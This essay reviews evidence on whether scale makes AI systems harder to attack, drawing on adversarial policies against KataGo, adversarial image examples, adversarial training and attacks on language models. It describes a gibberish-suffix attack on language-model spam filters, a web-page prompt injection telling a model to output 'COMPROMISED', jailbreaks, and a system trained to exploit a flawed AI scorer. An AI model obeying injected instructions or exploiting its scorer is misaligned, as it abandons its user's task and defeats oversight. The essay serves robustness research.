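# Whether scale makes AI systems harder to attack: evidence from Go, image recognition and language models

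## What it means for scale to buy robustness

Adversarial robustness is how well an AI system performs when someone chooses its inputs, or plays against it, in order to make it fail. Developers measure ordinary performance on inputs that nobody picked to cause trouble, and they have improved it largely through scale, meaning bigger models, more data and more computation. Whether scale also makes a system harder to attack is a separate question, and evidence on it comes from programs that play the board game Go, image classifiers and language models.

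Good average performance can hide very bad worst cases. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) points out that random testing can hardly distinguish a flawless system from one that fails once in every billion cases. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of hitting the failure. But attackers search for failures rather than sampling at random, and a single failure that they can reproduce at will may be all they need.

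### Attacks on images, Go programs and language models

An adversarial attack is a deliberate search for an input, or a line of play, on which a system fails. In the best-known example, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy took a photograph of a panda that a classifier labelled correctly and changed each pixel by no more than the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record. The classifier labelled the new picture "gibbon", although the two pictures look the same to a human.

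Goodfellow and his co-authors used simple arithmetic to explain how tiny changes to an image can fool a classifier. The simplest kind of classifier multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose there are *n* pixel values, the weights have an average size of *m*, and the attacker changes every pixel value by a tiny amount ε in whichever direction raises the total. The total then rises by ε × *m* × *n*. No single pixel changes visibly, but the total can change a lot because *n* is many thousands. They argued that neural networks behave linearly enough for the same attack to work on them.

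In Go, the attacker chooses moves instead of pixels. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes a trained adversary that beats the superhuman program KataGo but loses to human amateurs. It wins by steering KataGo into positions where the program lets a large ring of its own stones be captured.

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, turned language models into spam filters and attacked them. One of their test emails is a harmless automatic notice that a scheduled download has failed. The attack appends a short string of nonsense, beginning "honesty debtors rheumatoid stick wretched", which an algorithm has selected piece by piece to push the filter towards the wrong label. Attacks on assistants can be more readable. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material that a language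 model reads, to divert it from its user's task. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, planted text on a web page telling the model to output the word "COMPROMISED" instead of answering the user's question.

### What the attacker may know and change

An attack's success rate means little unless we know what the attacker was allowed to do. This is specified by the threat model, which Carlini and colleagues describe as assumptions about the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. The US standards agency NIST classifies attacks in much the same way in its taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025).

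Some attackers succeed if the system gives any wrong label, while others need a particular one. Someone hiding malware, for example, wants the detector to pass a malicious file as benign and gains nothing if it flags a benign file as malicious.

An attacker's knowledge ranges from white-box access, where the attacker has the complete model and its parameters, to black-box access, where the attacker can at most send queries and see the answers. The Go studies use grey-box access, which falls between the two. The attacker can run the victim's neural network on any position but cannot read its weights. Carlini and colleagues advise defenders to assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, as cryptographers do, because a system that withstands a fully informed attacker will also withstand an ignorant one, but the reverse does not hold.

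Image researchers usually limit an attacker's capabilities by capping the change to each pixel. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) sets the cap at 8/255, about 3% of the full brightness range. A Go adversary can place stones or pass, like any other player. The main attacks of Howe and colleagues add ten or twenty-five tokens (words or fragments of words) to the end of a text and leave the rest unchanged. Computation is also a capability, since most attacks get stronger the longer they run.

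A 40% attack success rate against a Go program therefore does not mean the same thing as a 40% rate against an image classifier. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) makes the general point that success rates from different threat models cannot be compared directly. We can still compare across fields whether the rate rises or falls with scale, and how fast, provided that the threat model stays the same within each field.

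When an attack is designed matters as much as the rules it follows. A fixed attack is designed before the defence and isn't changed in response to it. An adaptive attack comes afterwards. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines it as one that is constructed once the defence is completely specified, exploits knowledge of that defence, and is limited only by the threat model. A fixed attack can show whether developers have fixed a known weakness, but testing whether an attacker could find another requires an adaptive attack. The two tests can give very different results. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) examined a version of KataGo whose training had included examples of the known attack. The original adversary won none of its games against this version, but after further training against it, the adversary won 92%.

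A defence can even defeat a fixed attack without removing any weakness. Many attacks follow the gradient, which shows which small change to the input most increases the system's error. Some defences flatten or scramble the gradient, so a standard attack fails even though every harmful input still works. An attacker who notices can recover this information by querying the system or by measuring the error differently. For this reason, Carlini and colleagues call success against non-adaptive attacks necessary but not sufficient.

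A defence may be breakable even if its inventors have tried to attack it themselves. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented thirteen defences from leading conferences whose inventors had attempted adaptive evaluations, and found no single strategy that would have worked on all of them. Measured robustness is therefore only an upper bound on true robustness, and a better attack may lower it.

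### Three yardsticks

Each field measures robustness differently. In Go, researchers report the adversary's win rate, which is the share of games it wins. They also report the victim's visits, the number of search steps the program under attack takes before each move, because a program that searches more is usually harder to beat. Wang and colleagues also report how much compute it took to train and run the adversary. This figure matters because one could also beat KataGo by training a second KataGo for longer, which would show only that a stronger player beats a weaker one.

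Image researchers measure robustness with robust accuracy, which *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues, 2023) defines as the share of images that the classifier labels correctly under every change within a fixed limit. Nobody can check every change, so in practice researchers run a standard set of strong attacks and count the images that the classifier still labels correctly.

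Language-model researchers mostly report the attack success rate, the share of attempts or of attacked examples in which the attacker causes the intended failure. Howe and colleagues count only examples that the model handled correctly before the attack. Otherwise, mistakes the model was already making would count as successful attacks, and a larger model would look more robust merely because it makes fewer of them. On film reviews, for example, their smallest model was right about 86% of the time before any attack, and their largest about 96%.

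An invented example shows the size of the effect. A small model labels 60 of 100 images correctly, and an attack spoils 30 of those 60. A large model labels 90 correctly, and the same attack spoils 45. The attack success rate is 50% in both cases, so the attack works equally well on both models. Yet robust accuracy has risen from 30% to 45%. When both yardsticks refer to the same attack and the same images, the relation is

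robust accuracy = accuracy before the attack × (1 − attack success rate).

Robust accuracy can rise because a model resists attacks better, performs better on ordinary inputs, or both, so one has to check its accuracy before the attack to know which.

Both measures also depend on the attack leaving the right answer unchanged. For example, a picture of a horse should still be a picture of a horse after a tiny alteration. This is usually true, but Bartoldson and his co-authors found attacked images that even human viewers no longer thought fit the original label.

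### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

The most direct defence is to train a system on attacks against it so that it learns to withstand them. This is adversarial training. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it the form that later work has built on. For a training set of *N* images it reads:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\;\max_{\delta_i\in\mathcal{S}}\;L(\theta,\,x_i+\delta_i,\,y_i)$$

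Here $x_i$ is the *i*-th image and $y_i$ is its correct label. The sum $\sum$ runs over all *N* images, and dividing by *N* gives the average. The attacker adds a change $\delta_i$ to each image, chosen from $\mathcal{S}$, the set of changes that the threat model permits, for instance all those that move no pixel by more than 8/255. *L* is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse, and θ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

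The inner "max" represents the attack, which is the permitted change that does the most damage to each image. The outer "min" represents the defence, which is the choice of parameters that makes this worst-case damage as small as possible on average. If the result were near zero, no attack in $\mathcal{S}$ would succeed, but this guarantee would not cover changes outside $\mathcal{S}$.

No one can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so developers approximate it in small steps. They start from a random permitted change, nudge every pixel in the direction that raises the loss, pull back any pixel that has gone past the limit, and repeat. Mądry and his co-authors ran this procedure from 100,000 random starting points on each of several images and found that the runs ended at very similar losses. They conjectured from this that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much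 better. Because every step of training now includes an attack, training takes more computation. According to Bartoldson and colleagues, a round of training with the usual ten-step attack takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary round.

The idea is older than the formula. Goodfellow and colleagues had already used a one-step attack in training, which cut a network's error on attacked handwritten digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. They tested with the same attack they had used in training, so the figure is little evidence of how the network would do against a stronger one.

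Outside images, the set $\mathcal{S}$ is no longer simple to define, and developers train in rounds. In each round, Howe and colleagues attacked the current model, added 200 new attacked examples to a pool, and trained on a mixture of that pool and clean data. Tseng and colleagues similarly alternated between training an adversary and a victim in Go. Zaremba and colleagues see a basic obstacle for language models, because adversarial training requires the developer to know the set of possible attacks in advance, and nobody can list every text an attacker might write.

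### Three things that can grow

"Scale" can mean at least three things. A developer can build a larger model and train it on more data, without considering attackers. A developer can also scale up adversarial training, with more rounds, stronger attacks in each round, or more examples to attack. Finally, a developer can increase inference-time compute, the computation done when a system is in use, such as a language model's reasoning before it answers or a Go program's visits before it moves. Zaremba and colleagues stress that they let their models reason more without telling them anything about the attacks. They also note that extra reasoning improves ordinary performance, whereas interventions for robustness often degrade it.

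Studies do not always separate the effect of scale from the effect of adversarial training. Bartoldson and colleagues varied model size and data size but trained every model adversarially, so any improvement in their results reflects larger-scale adversarial training rather than size alone. Howe and colleagues tested models of different sizes both before and after adversarial training, which makes it possible to separate the two effects.

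Researchers who measure such effects often fit a scaling law, a formula that predicts performance from model size, data or compute. The usual form is a power law, in which multiplying one quantity by a given factor always multiplies the other by a fixed factor, so the points lie on a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. If the exponent is small, that second factor is close to one, and even a tenfold increase in model size, data or compute brings only a modest gain. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) showed that the ordinary performance of language models follows power laws, and Debenedetti and Bartoldson, with their respective colleagues, have since fitted similar laws to the robustness of image classifiers.

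### Three standards for "buying" robustness

The claim that scale improves robustness can mean three things of very different strength. The weakest is that an attacker with a fixed budget, such as the same number of attack steps or the same adversary, succeeds less often. A stronger claim is that the attacker needs more computation or money to reach a stated success rate. The strongest is that the amount the attacker needs grows as fast as the amount the defender spends.

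For Go, Tseng and colleagues turn the second and third standards into definitions. They define a program's "training-compute robustness" as the least computation needed to train an adversary that beats it at a chosen rate while using no more computation per move than the program does. Dividing this by the computation used to train the program gives the relative version. At a win rate of 50%, this ratio is at most one, because an attacker could use the same amount of computation to train an equally strong program and win half the games. Experiments give only an upper bound on the computation an attack needs, because an untried attack might need less.

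Howe and colleagues approach the third standard through the offence-defence balance, which is how fast the attacker's computation must grow relative to the defender's. They plot the computation an attacker needs for a 2% success rate against the computation used for adversarial training, with both axes logarithmic. A slope of one means that when the defender doubles the computation used for training, the attacker must also double theirs to keep the same success rate, while a slope below one means the attacker needs less than double.

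A second invented example shows how far the standards can diverge. Suppose that attack cost doubles each time training cost grows tenfold:

| Training cost | Attack cost | Attack cost as a share of training cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 200 | 2% |
| 100,000 | 400 | 0.4% |

An attacker with a budget of 150 can break the first system but neither of the others, so scale has increased robustness by the first standard. It has also done so by the second, since attack cost has risen fourfold. By the third standard, however, the defender is quickly falling behind, because the ratio of attack cost to training cost drops fivefold with every tenfold increase in training cost. On a plot like the one Howe and colleagues use, the slope would be about 0.3.

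Which standard matters depends on the attacker. If the attacker's resources are small and will stay small, raising the absolute amount an attack requires may be enough protection, but if they grow along with the defender's, the ratio between the two matters more. That ratio depends on which of the defender's compute is counted. The Go figures divide by all the compute used to train the victim, while the slope for language models counts only adversarial training. Inference-time compute differs from both because the defender has to spend it again at every use. On the attacker's side, the figures usually measure what it takes to find an exploit for the first time. Repeating one can take far less effort, as it did when human experts learned to play the winning strategy against KataGo themselves.

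## Three views of what scale does for robustness

Because scale has made AI systems better at so many tasks, people hoped it would also make them harder to attack. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI, describes this as a common assumption among safety researchers. *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* (2024), a later post from the same organisation, describes the hope that models will become substantially more robust as developers keep enlarging them and add some safety training before release.

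FAR.AI's researchers doubt that scale makes AI systems harder to attack, because they think a system can become very capable without becoming robust. Others blame weak robustness on how developers have used their compute, and expect larger gains when more of it goes into defence. A third possible view is that this is not a single question, because a Go program, an image classifier and a language model fail for unrelated reasons.

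### Capability does not bring robustness

FAR.AI's first argument is that, as far as its researchers knew in 2023, no machine-learning system that solved a non-trivial problem had ever withstood a well-resourced attack. Attackers had broken some defences, and nobody had yet tried hard to break the rest. The researchers granted that ordinary software has much the same record. But software security has improved so much that most attackers can't break into a major operating system remotely, while very simple attacks often work against machine-learning systems.

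Nicholas Carlini gave the best-known summary of that record in a 2024 talk, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*. He said researchers had written over nine thousand papers in ten years and had "made very limited progress on this one small problem", by which he meant small changes to images. He showed a defence from that year's leading computer security conference that labelled 92% of ordinary images correctly. Changing one character in the attack code, which reversed the attack's direction, cut the defence's accuracy under attack to 5%. The best defences had done better. In 2020, their results were on track to reach about 90% robust accuracy by 2024, but they then levelled off.

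Carlini acknowledged that researchers may have set themselves too hard a problem by assuming an attacker who had complete access to the model and could alter any pixel. He was also discussing defences in general, not scale. Nine thousand papers might have failed because the ideas were poor or because nobody paid for enough computation, and we can't tell which from the count alone.

FAR.AI's researchers also argued that making a system robust lowers its accuracy, an effect they called a "robustness tax". Their example was DensePure, which in 2022 held the record for certified accuracy, the share of images for which one can prove that no change within a given size will produce a wrong label. On unaltered photographs from ImageNet, a standard test collection, DensePure was right 84% of the time, which ordinary classifiers had achieved four years earlier. Its certified accuracy fell to 54.6%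 for changes still too small to see. If every robust system loses accuracy in this way, the most capable system at any moment is likely to be one whose developer has not made it robust. Robustness would then come later, but it would still be possible. Gleave, who co-founded FAR.AI, has said that no theorem rules out a system that is superhuman in both capability and robustness.

FAR.AI's researchers studied Go partly to test the objection that these classifiers are simply not good enough yet. They expected Go programs to be unusually hard to exploit, because such programs are designed to withstand an opponent and search ahead before they move, which with unlimited computation would lead to perfect play. The ring attack beat KataGo anyway. The essay also cites work in which language models, the most general systems of the time, remained exploitable after heavy adversarial training, which counts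 against the idea that breadth matters more than skill at one task.

The essay qualifies this view by conceding that capability often does help, and that pretraining, the first and most general stage of training, makes image classifiers more robust. It also calls it plausible that current systems offer only "a facsimile of intelligence" and that truly intelligent ones would lose many of these weaknesses. It gives a 20% chance that someone solves robustness before transformative AI (AI powerful enough to remake society), a 45% chance that someone solves it afterward, and a 35% chance that no one ever does. "Solved" here means only that attackers cannot cause a catastrophe, though they might still cheat an AI system in a trade.

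The 45% is based partly on the history of cryptography. Codebreakers kept pace with codemakers for decades. The DES cipher of 1975 was broken in 1999, but its successor AES, adopted in 2001, had still held up to scrutiny when the essay appeared. The researchers thought AI security might reach a similar turning point, with defences that are hard to discover but very hard to break once found.

The essay's argument about scaling depends on how fast robustness improves compared with capability as systems grow. The gap between them widens if robustness improves more slowly, stays the same if both improve at the same rate, and closes if robustness improves faster. In early 2024 Gleave expected it to widen. In *Exploitable by Default*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he estimated "very loosely" that capability was improving ten times as fast as robustness when only model size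 changed. This was little more than an educated guess, based on small, undefended models and an attack that his team had weakened because the full-strength version defeated every model.

FAR.AI's researchers would be surprised if attacks from 2020 still defeated the AI systems of 2040, but not if new attacks did. Testing this view therefore requires adaptive attacks, which are designed against the system being tested.

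By October 2024 Gleave had more results to draw on. In *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?*, Gleave (2024) asked whether the first models able to cause large-scale harm would still be vulnerable to simple jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do what its developers trained it to refuse. He said that size alone improved robustness weakly and unevenly. Adversarial training helped much more predictably, but the defender needed orders of magnitude more resources than the attacker. He thought attackers still had a strong advantage, which hardly changed with size because a bigger model is harder to exploit but also more valuable to exploit. He suspected that some jailbreaks, such as persuading a model to play a character, might work better on more capable models because they have learned more of the accidental patterns in their training text. But he expected enough adversarial training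 to defend against attacks that append strings of nonsense to a prompt.

FAR.AI worried most about the effect on plans for making advanced AI safe. Many of these plans use one AI system to train or check another. For example, a model may score answers in place of a human judge. Training then pushes the main system towards whatever scores highest, including answers that exploit the scorer's mistakes, even if no human is attacking the system. The researchers therefore preferred plans that would still work if a component failed. On the podcast, Gleave compared this to bank security. Banks are easy to rob because tellers hand over the cash when threatened, but few people try because branches hold little money and the police respond.

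Gleave has since changed his mind about part of this. He said in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* in 2026 that he had spent much of his career arguing that attackers had the advantage. He now thought that defence was dominant "with the right technologies" on one problem, stopping language models from giving detailed help with harmful requests over many turns of conversation. Developers can combine account bans, separate monitoring systems and trained refusals. An attacker has to keep the model cooperating for thousands of tokens without triggering any of these defences, whereas an attack on an image classifier only has to change one label. He was more pessimistic about dual-use requests, such as security questions that both defenders and criminals ask.

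That same summer, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) still wrote in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that developers' safeguards "are not robust". The two statements are compatible if one describes the present and the other describes where things are heading. Gleave changed his mind because of layered defences, not smarter models, so his update doesn't undermine the claim about capability. It does weaken the forecast that robustness must keep falling behind.

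### Scale works when developers spend it on defence

Zaremba and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, start from the same talk by Carlini. They quote him as saying that the field "got nowhere", which is harsher than the published transcript. They agree with FAR.AI that bigger models have not solved the problem, but they conclude that developers had scaled the wrong thing. They say extra pretraining compute had brought little or no robustness by itself, and they cite Ren and colleagues (2024), who found that models with more pretraining compute tended to be less robust on jailbreak tests.

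Image researchers had already tried scaling adversarial training instead. Ordinary training rewards a classifier for being right on average, so there is little reason to expect more of it to fix the worst case. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024), Zeyu Wang and co-authors (not the Go team) enlarged both the models and the datasets. Zaremba and colleagues report that this raised robust accuracy on ImageNet by more than ten percentage points over earlier work. If this approach is right, robust accuracy should keep rising as long as developers pay for more attacked examples, and the plateau that Carlini described would partly reflect small budgets. But Howe and colleagues note that Debenedetti's and Bartoldson's teams, which measured the trend, both concluded that scale alone is not a full solution for images.

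In language models, size may matter mainly because it makes adversarial training more effective. Gleave reported that larger models were not much more robust to begin with, but that adversarial training protected them better against attacks it had not included. Howe and colleagues, including Gleave, projected that sufficiently large, adversarially trained models might eventually take more resources to attack than to defend, although attackers had the advantage at every size they tested. This is the most hopeful forecast from the scaling studies, and it depends on a trend continuing well beyond the model sizes studied. It is also hard to reconcile with Gleave's remark in the talk that the balance between attack and defense hardly changes with size.

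Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI hope that reasoning will make models more robust, because additional inference-time compute, unlike adversarial training, doesn't require a list of attacks. To explain why reasoning might help, they describe what a model needs to respond safely under attack. It must separate the parts of its input so that it can tell data from instructions. Someone must have specified what is allowed, and the model must know that specification. It must also apply the specification to cases unlike those in its training, because attackers will supply such cases.

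They claim that reasoning helps a model only to apply its specification. They compare the model to a judge and the specification to the law. A judge with more time makes fewer unreasonable mistakes, but thinking longer does not close a loophole in the law. Where a rule is clear, such as an order to ignore everything inside a marked passage, attacks should succeed less often as the model reasons more, and in many of their tests the success rate did fall towards zero. Where a rule is open to interpretation, reasoning should help much less. For example, someone who wants help with plagiarism can ask how people got away with it in the past, and a careful model may correctly conclude that the rules permit a general answer. Gleave's optimism in 2026 likewise did not extend to requests that have both good and bad uses.

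Reasoning makes a model better at nearly everything, so if it also makes the model more robust, perhaps greater ability does bring robustness. Zaremba and colleagues anticipate a version of this objection, that they are presenting a gain in capability as a gain in safety. They answer that more pretraining went with *less* robustness on similar tests, so the benefit of reasoning can't just come from general ability. This is weak evidence, because the correlation is across models that probably differ in many other ways. But the distinction between reasoning and general ability is still worth keeping, because a model can know more without checking its answers more carefully.

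Neither group based its case on Go, but their arguments imply that adversarial training should harden a program against the ring attack, as should search with more visits per move. FAR.AI warns in its essay that although search did make KataGo harder to beat, no practical amount may be enough if the underlying network has a deep enough flaw.

### Each failure has its own cause

FAR.AI and the OpenAI team both treat robustness as one problem that appears in different systems. One can object that the failures resemble each other only superficially and that each system fails for its own reasons. This objection combines findings from several people, who do not necessarily hold it themselves.

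David Wu, the creator of KataGo, offers an explanation of the ring attack in the forum discussion below *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a post about the attack. In Go, connected stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to it are its liberties. The opponent captures a group by filling its last liberty, so a player needs to count them. KataGo's network was convolutional, so in each layer, every point on the board received information only from the points around it. A count of a large group's liberties therefore had to travel along the group one step at a time.

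Wu suggested that the network had learned a simple way to count a group's liberties. At each stone, it adds that stone's liberties to the count arriving from one side and passes the total to the other. This works for a group that branches like a tree, but when a group closes into a ring, the count can go round again and include the same liberties twice. A ring with eight liberties might then appear to have sixteen, and KataGo would leave it undefended until too late. Avoiding the mistake takes a more complicated calculation, and training put little pressure on the network to learn one because, by Wu's estimate, large rings of this kind occur naturally in fewer than one game in a thousand.

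Wu had some evidence for this. When he edited a position so that the ring was broken but the stones inside were still surrounded, KataGo usually judged it correctly. Once a few tenths of a percent of its training games started with such rings on the board, its predictions improved dramatically within two months. Wu was more than 70% confident that the design of the network and the scarcity of relevant training data were the main reasons for the weakness, even if the details of his account were wrong. But he was reasoning from how the program behaved and had not traced the calculation inside it.

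Little of this applies to the panda that a classifier labelled a gibbon. Goodfellow and colleagues attributed that error to the combined effect of thousands of tiny changes to the image, not to a rare shape. Prompt injection works when a model fails to separate data from instructions. Gleave suspected that jailbreaks work because safety training is often superficial.

Carlini told Gleave that text might be easier to defend than images, because an image classifier takes in about a million continuous numbers, whereas a prompt may have only a thousand words, each drawn from a vocabulary of about a hundred thousand tokens. But he thought text defences would be much harder to evaluate. He could test an image defence in two days, and he doubted that anyone knew how to do the same for a language model.

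If the causes are local, fixes should be local too, and they should last. KataGo would recover once it had trained on enough ring-shaped groups. Nobody could use the rate at which image classifiers improve to forecast anything about language models, and an exploit against a Go program would be evidence only about Go programs.

Parts of the same forum discussion support the opposite view. Wu had tried ring positions on three other Go programs, Leela Zero, ELF and MiniGo, and all three badly misjudged them. He concluded that the weakness was common to programs that combine convolutional networks with training in the style of DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned Go by playing against itself. He had no idea whether a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, would do any better. FAR.AI later built a Go program around a transformer, and Gleave said on The Cognitive Revolution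 that it was vulnerable too. This is evidence against the part of Wu's explanation about convolutional networks, though the part about rare data may still be correct.

A member of the team behind the attack suggested self-play as another possible cause, since a program that only plays copies of itself may never meet an opponent who searches for its blind spots. Another commenter thought the cause could be specific to Go programs even if no patch ever lasts. If a network could not learn to handle rings in general, an adversary that built rings in the top left corner would only teach it to treat that corner as dangerous. When the adversary moved to the top right, the network would learn about that corner and forget what it had learned about the top left, and this cycle would repeat around the board indefinitely.

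A further comment, which describes two rules for counting liberties, makes the objection look even weaker. One rule lists every distinct empty point, and the other adds them up stone by stone without tracking which have already been counted. The rules agree in almost every natural game, and the second is easier to compute, so a network trained on examples can easily learn it. Any system that learns from examples could similarly adopt a shortcut that works on nearly all its training data but fails on the cases an attacker looks for. Gleave's worry that language models pick up accidental patterns is of the same kind. A failure whose details are specific to one field can therefore arise in a way that is common to many. FAR.AI's expectation of recurring weaknesses would then still stand, but this would not justify applying numbers from one field to another.

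### Where the views part

FAR.AI and OpenAI both think that pretraining a larger model does little for robustness by itself. Testing this requires comparing models of different sizes, all without defensive training, under the same attack. If robustness rose strongly and consistently with size, that would count against both of them and revive the original hope that greater ability alone makes systems harder to attack.

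They disagree more about defensive training, largely because of how they count the compute it takes. An image researcher can point to rising robust accuracy, while Gleave compares the compute used by defender and attacker. In his 2024 talk he said that doubling the compute for adversarial training doubled the compute an attacker needed, but that the defender was already using far more. Howe and colleagues later reported slopes below one, meaning that doubling the defender's compute less than doubled the attacker's. Defences can also worsen ordinary performance, a loss called the robustness tax, and those that do may never reach users.

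Zaremba and colleagues expect large gains in robustness from reasoning wherever the rule is clear, but FAR.AI's experience with search in Go is a reason for caution. The gains will depend partly on whether attackers can learn to interfere with the reasoning.

It is harder to tell whether the models that companies release follow any of these trends. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, described two years of attacking leading models for the UK AI Security Institute. He recalled people expecting that smarter models would understand what an attacker was trying to do and refuse. Some safeguards had improved a lot, he said, but mainly because companies had put effort and money into them, and his team had still broken every model it tried to test. FAR.AI could cite his team's success as support for its view, while those who believe in defensive spending could cite the improved safeguards. The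 effects of ability and investment are hard to separate because a company with a very capable model may also have more to spend on protecting it.

Whether there is a shared cause remains an open question. In its essay, FAR.AI proposed looking for exploits in Leela Chess Zero, a chess program built on AlphaZero's methods, and in programs trained by something other than plain self-play, such as DeepNash, which plays the board game Stratego. Weaknesses in those programs would be evidence against Go or self-play as the cause. According to the forum post, KataGo's understanding of Go may contain only one or two bugs that adversarial training can remove, or so many errors that a new adversary can always find another. Repeatedly attacking and repairing the same program can help show which is true.

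## Does a stronger Go program become harder to exploit?

If strength alone could make an AI system hard to attack, we would probably see it in Go, where the best programs are far better than any human. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. KataGo, an open-source program that Wu published in 2019, chooses its moves with a neural network and a search. Given a position, the network assigns a probability to each possible move and estimates who will win. The search explores likely continuations, runs the network on the positions it reaches, and picks the move with the best prospects. Each step of this search is called a visit.

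KataGo learned through self-play, playing a very large number of games against itself. Training then adjusts the network so that its move probabilities move closer to the moves the search ranked highest, and its estimates closer to the actual results. A better network improves the search, which produces better games to learn from. In theory, an idealised version of this process ends in a strategy that no opponent can exploit.

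The process has produced strong programs. In the Elo ratings used for Go, a player rated 200 points above an opponent wins about three games in four. The highest rating any human had reached by May 2024 was 3,877. Tseng and colleagues estimated that KataGo's December 2023 network would rate 3,951 with only 64 visits per move, and its June 2022 network about 5,100 with 4,096 visits.

### Training an opponent against a frozen program

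Wang and colleagues trained their adversary with a modified form of self-play. The adversary plays against a copy of KataGo whose network is fixed, and it learns only from its own moves because the aim is to beat KataGo, not imitate it. When it searches, it uses its own network to choose its moves and KataGo's network to predict the replies. This prediction is crude because it leaves out KataGo's search, but simulating that search would multiply the computation by KataGo's number of visits.

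The adversary's network starts with random weights and would lose every game to a full-strength opponent. Training therefore begins against an early, weak version of KataGo and moves on to a stronger one whenever the adversary wins often enough. Once the adversary can beat the newest network with KataGo's search turned off, the frozen KataGo gets more and more search visits per move. The adversary's network has about one million parameters, while the KataGo network it learned to beat has about 47 million.

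The first weakness this method found was in how KataGo ended games. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and under the rules KataGo was using, an area scores for a player only if no enemy stones remain in it. The adversary left some hopeless stones in KataGo's territory. KataGo passed without capturing them, the adversary passed too, and KataGo lost on points. This adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, after only 20 GPU-days of training (days of work by one V100, an older Nvidia graphics processor). Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

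They attacked the patched program the same way and found the cyclic attack, the ring attack described earlier. The adversary starts with a small group of stones in an area that KataGo will come to dominate. KataGo surrounds the group with stones that join into a closed ring. The adversary then encloses the ring from outside and gradually fills its liberties, the empty points next to it. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group in the middle, which has few liberties of its own, but it plays elsewhere. For most of the game, its network estimates its chance of winning at above 99%. That estimate often collapses only one move before the adversary captures the ring.

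Human amateurs beat this adversary because they see the threat and capture the group in the middle. If the ring fails, the adversary has few other ways to win. Wang and colleagues treat these losses as evidence that the adversary is not simply a stronger player than KataGo. As in rock-paper-scissors, its strategy can beat one opponent and lose to another regardless of their overall strength.

With 4,096 visits per move, KataGo lost 97.3% of 1,000 games to the cyclic adversary. Training the adversary took 2,223 GPU-days. Wang and colleagues estimated that this was 14% of the compute used to train KataGo, but Tseng and colleagues later estimated KataGo's training at 21,681 GPU-days, which would make the share about 10%.

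The attack also transferred to other Go programs. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but the adversary was still using KataGo's network to predict its opponents' replies, and it is too weak to win such games by ordinary play. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, did much better. After studying the adversary's games, he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, with no computer help. He also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each had 100,000 visits per move.

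### Adding ring positions to KataGo's training

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which a ring attack was already under way, and they later raised that share. By May 2023 the original adversary won none of 50 games against the newest network, even when KataGo used only 32 visits. To find what had changed inside the networks, Wang and colleagues compared two positions that differed by one stone, which either closed the ring or broke it. The difference showed up mainly in a few channels of one layer. Training on ring positions had changed those channels in much the same way as breaking the ring did, so the training seems to have altered the part of the network involved in the mistake.

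The defence did not remove the weakness. After another 1,155 GPU-days of training against the defended networks, the adversary won 47% of games at 4,096 visits and 7 of 40 games at 100,000. Tseng and colleagues repeated the test on two later networks. The one from December 2023 had received over three times as much training on ring positions as the May 2023 network, and a retrained adversary beat it in 65% of games at 4,096 visits. KataGo's developers then added positions from that adversary's games to the training data. By May 2024 that adversary's win rate had dropped to 3%, but another retrained adversary, which built larger, oblong rings, won 75% of games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536. The 92% mentioned earlier for this defence comes from the introduction to Tseng and colleagues' paper, which doesn't give the number of visits, so the 75% and 56% are better guides to how KataGo would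 fare when it uses a lot of search.

KataGo does not seem to have become steadily harder to exploit as its training compute grew from about 25,900 GPU-days in May 2023 to 41,500 in May 2024. The compute used to train each adversary, including the earlier versions it started from, was 13% of KataGo's in May 2023, 13% in December 2023 and 9% in May 2024. Someone who already has an earlier adversary needs only the extra training, which took 1,155, 1,098 and 293 GPU-days respectively. The last figure is 0.7% of KataGo's training compute at that point.

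This doesn't prove that KataGo became easier to attack. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the December 2023 adversary was slow to train because its curriculum was long and because it happened to learn a narrow version of the attack that was hard to improve. Still, giving KataGo 60% more training and several times as many ring positions did not visibly increase the training needed for the next attack.

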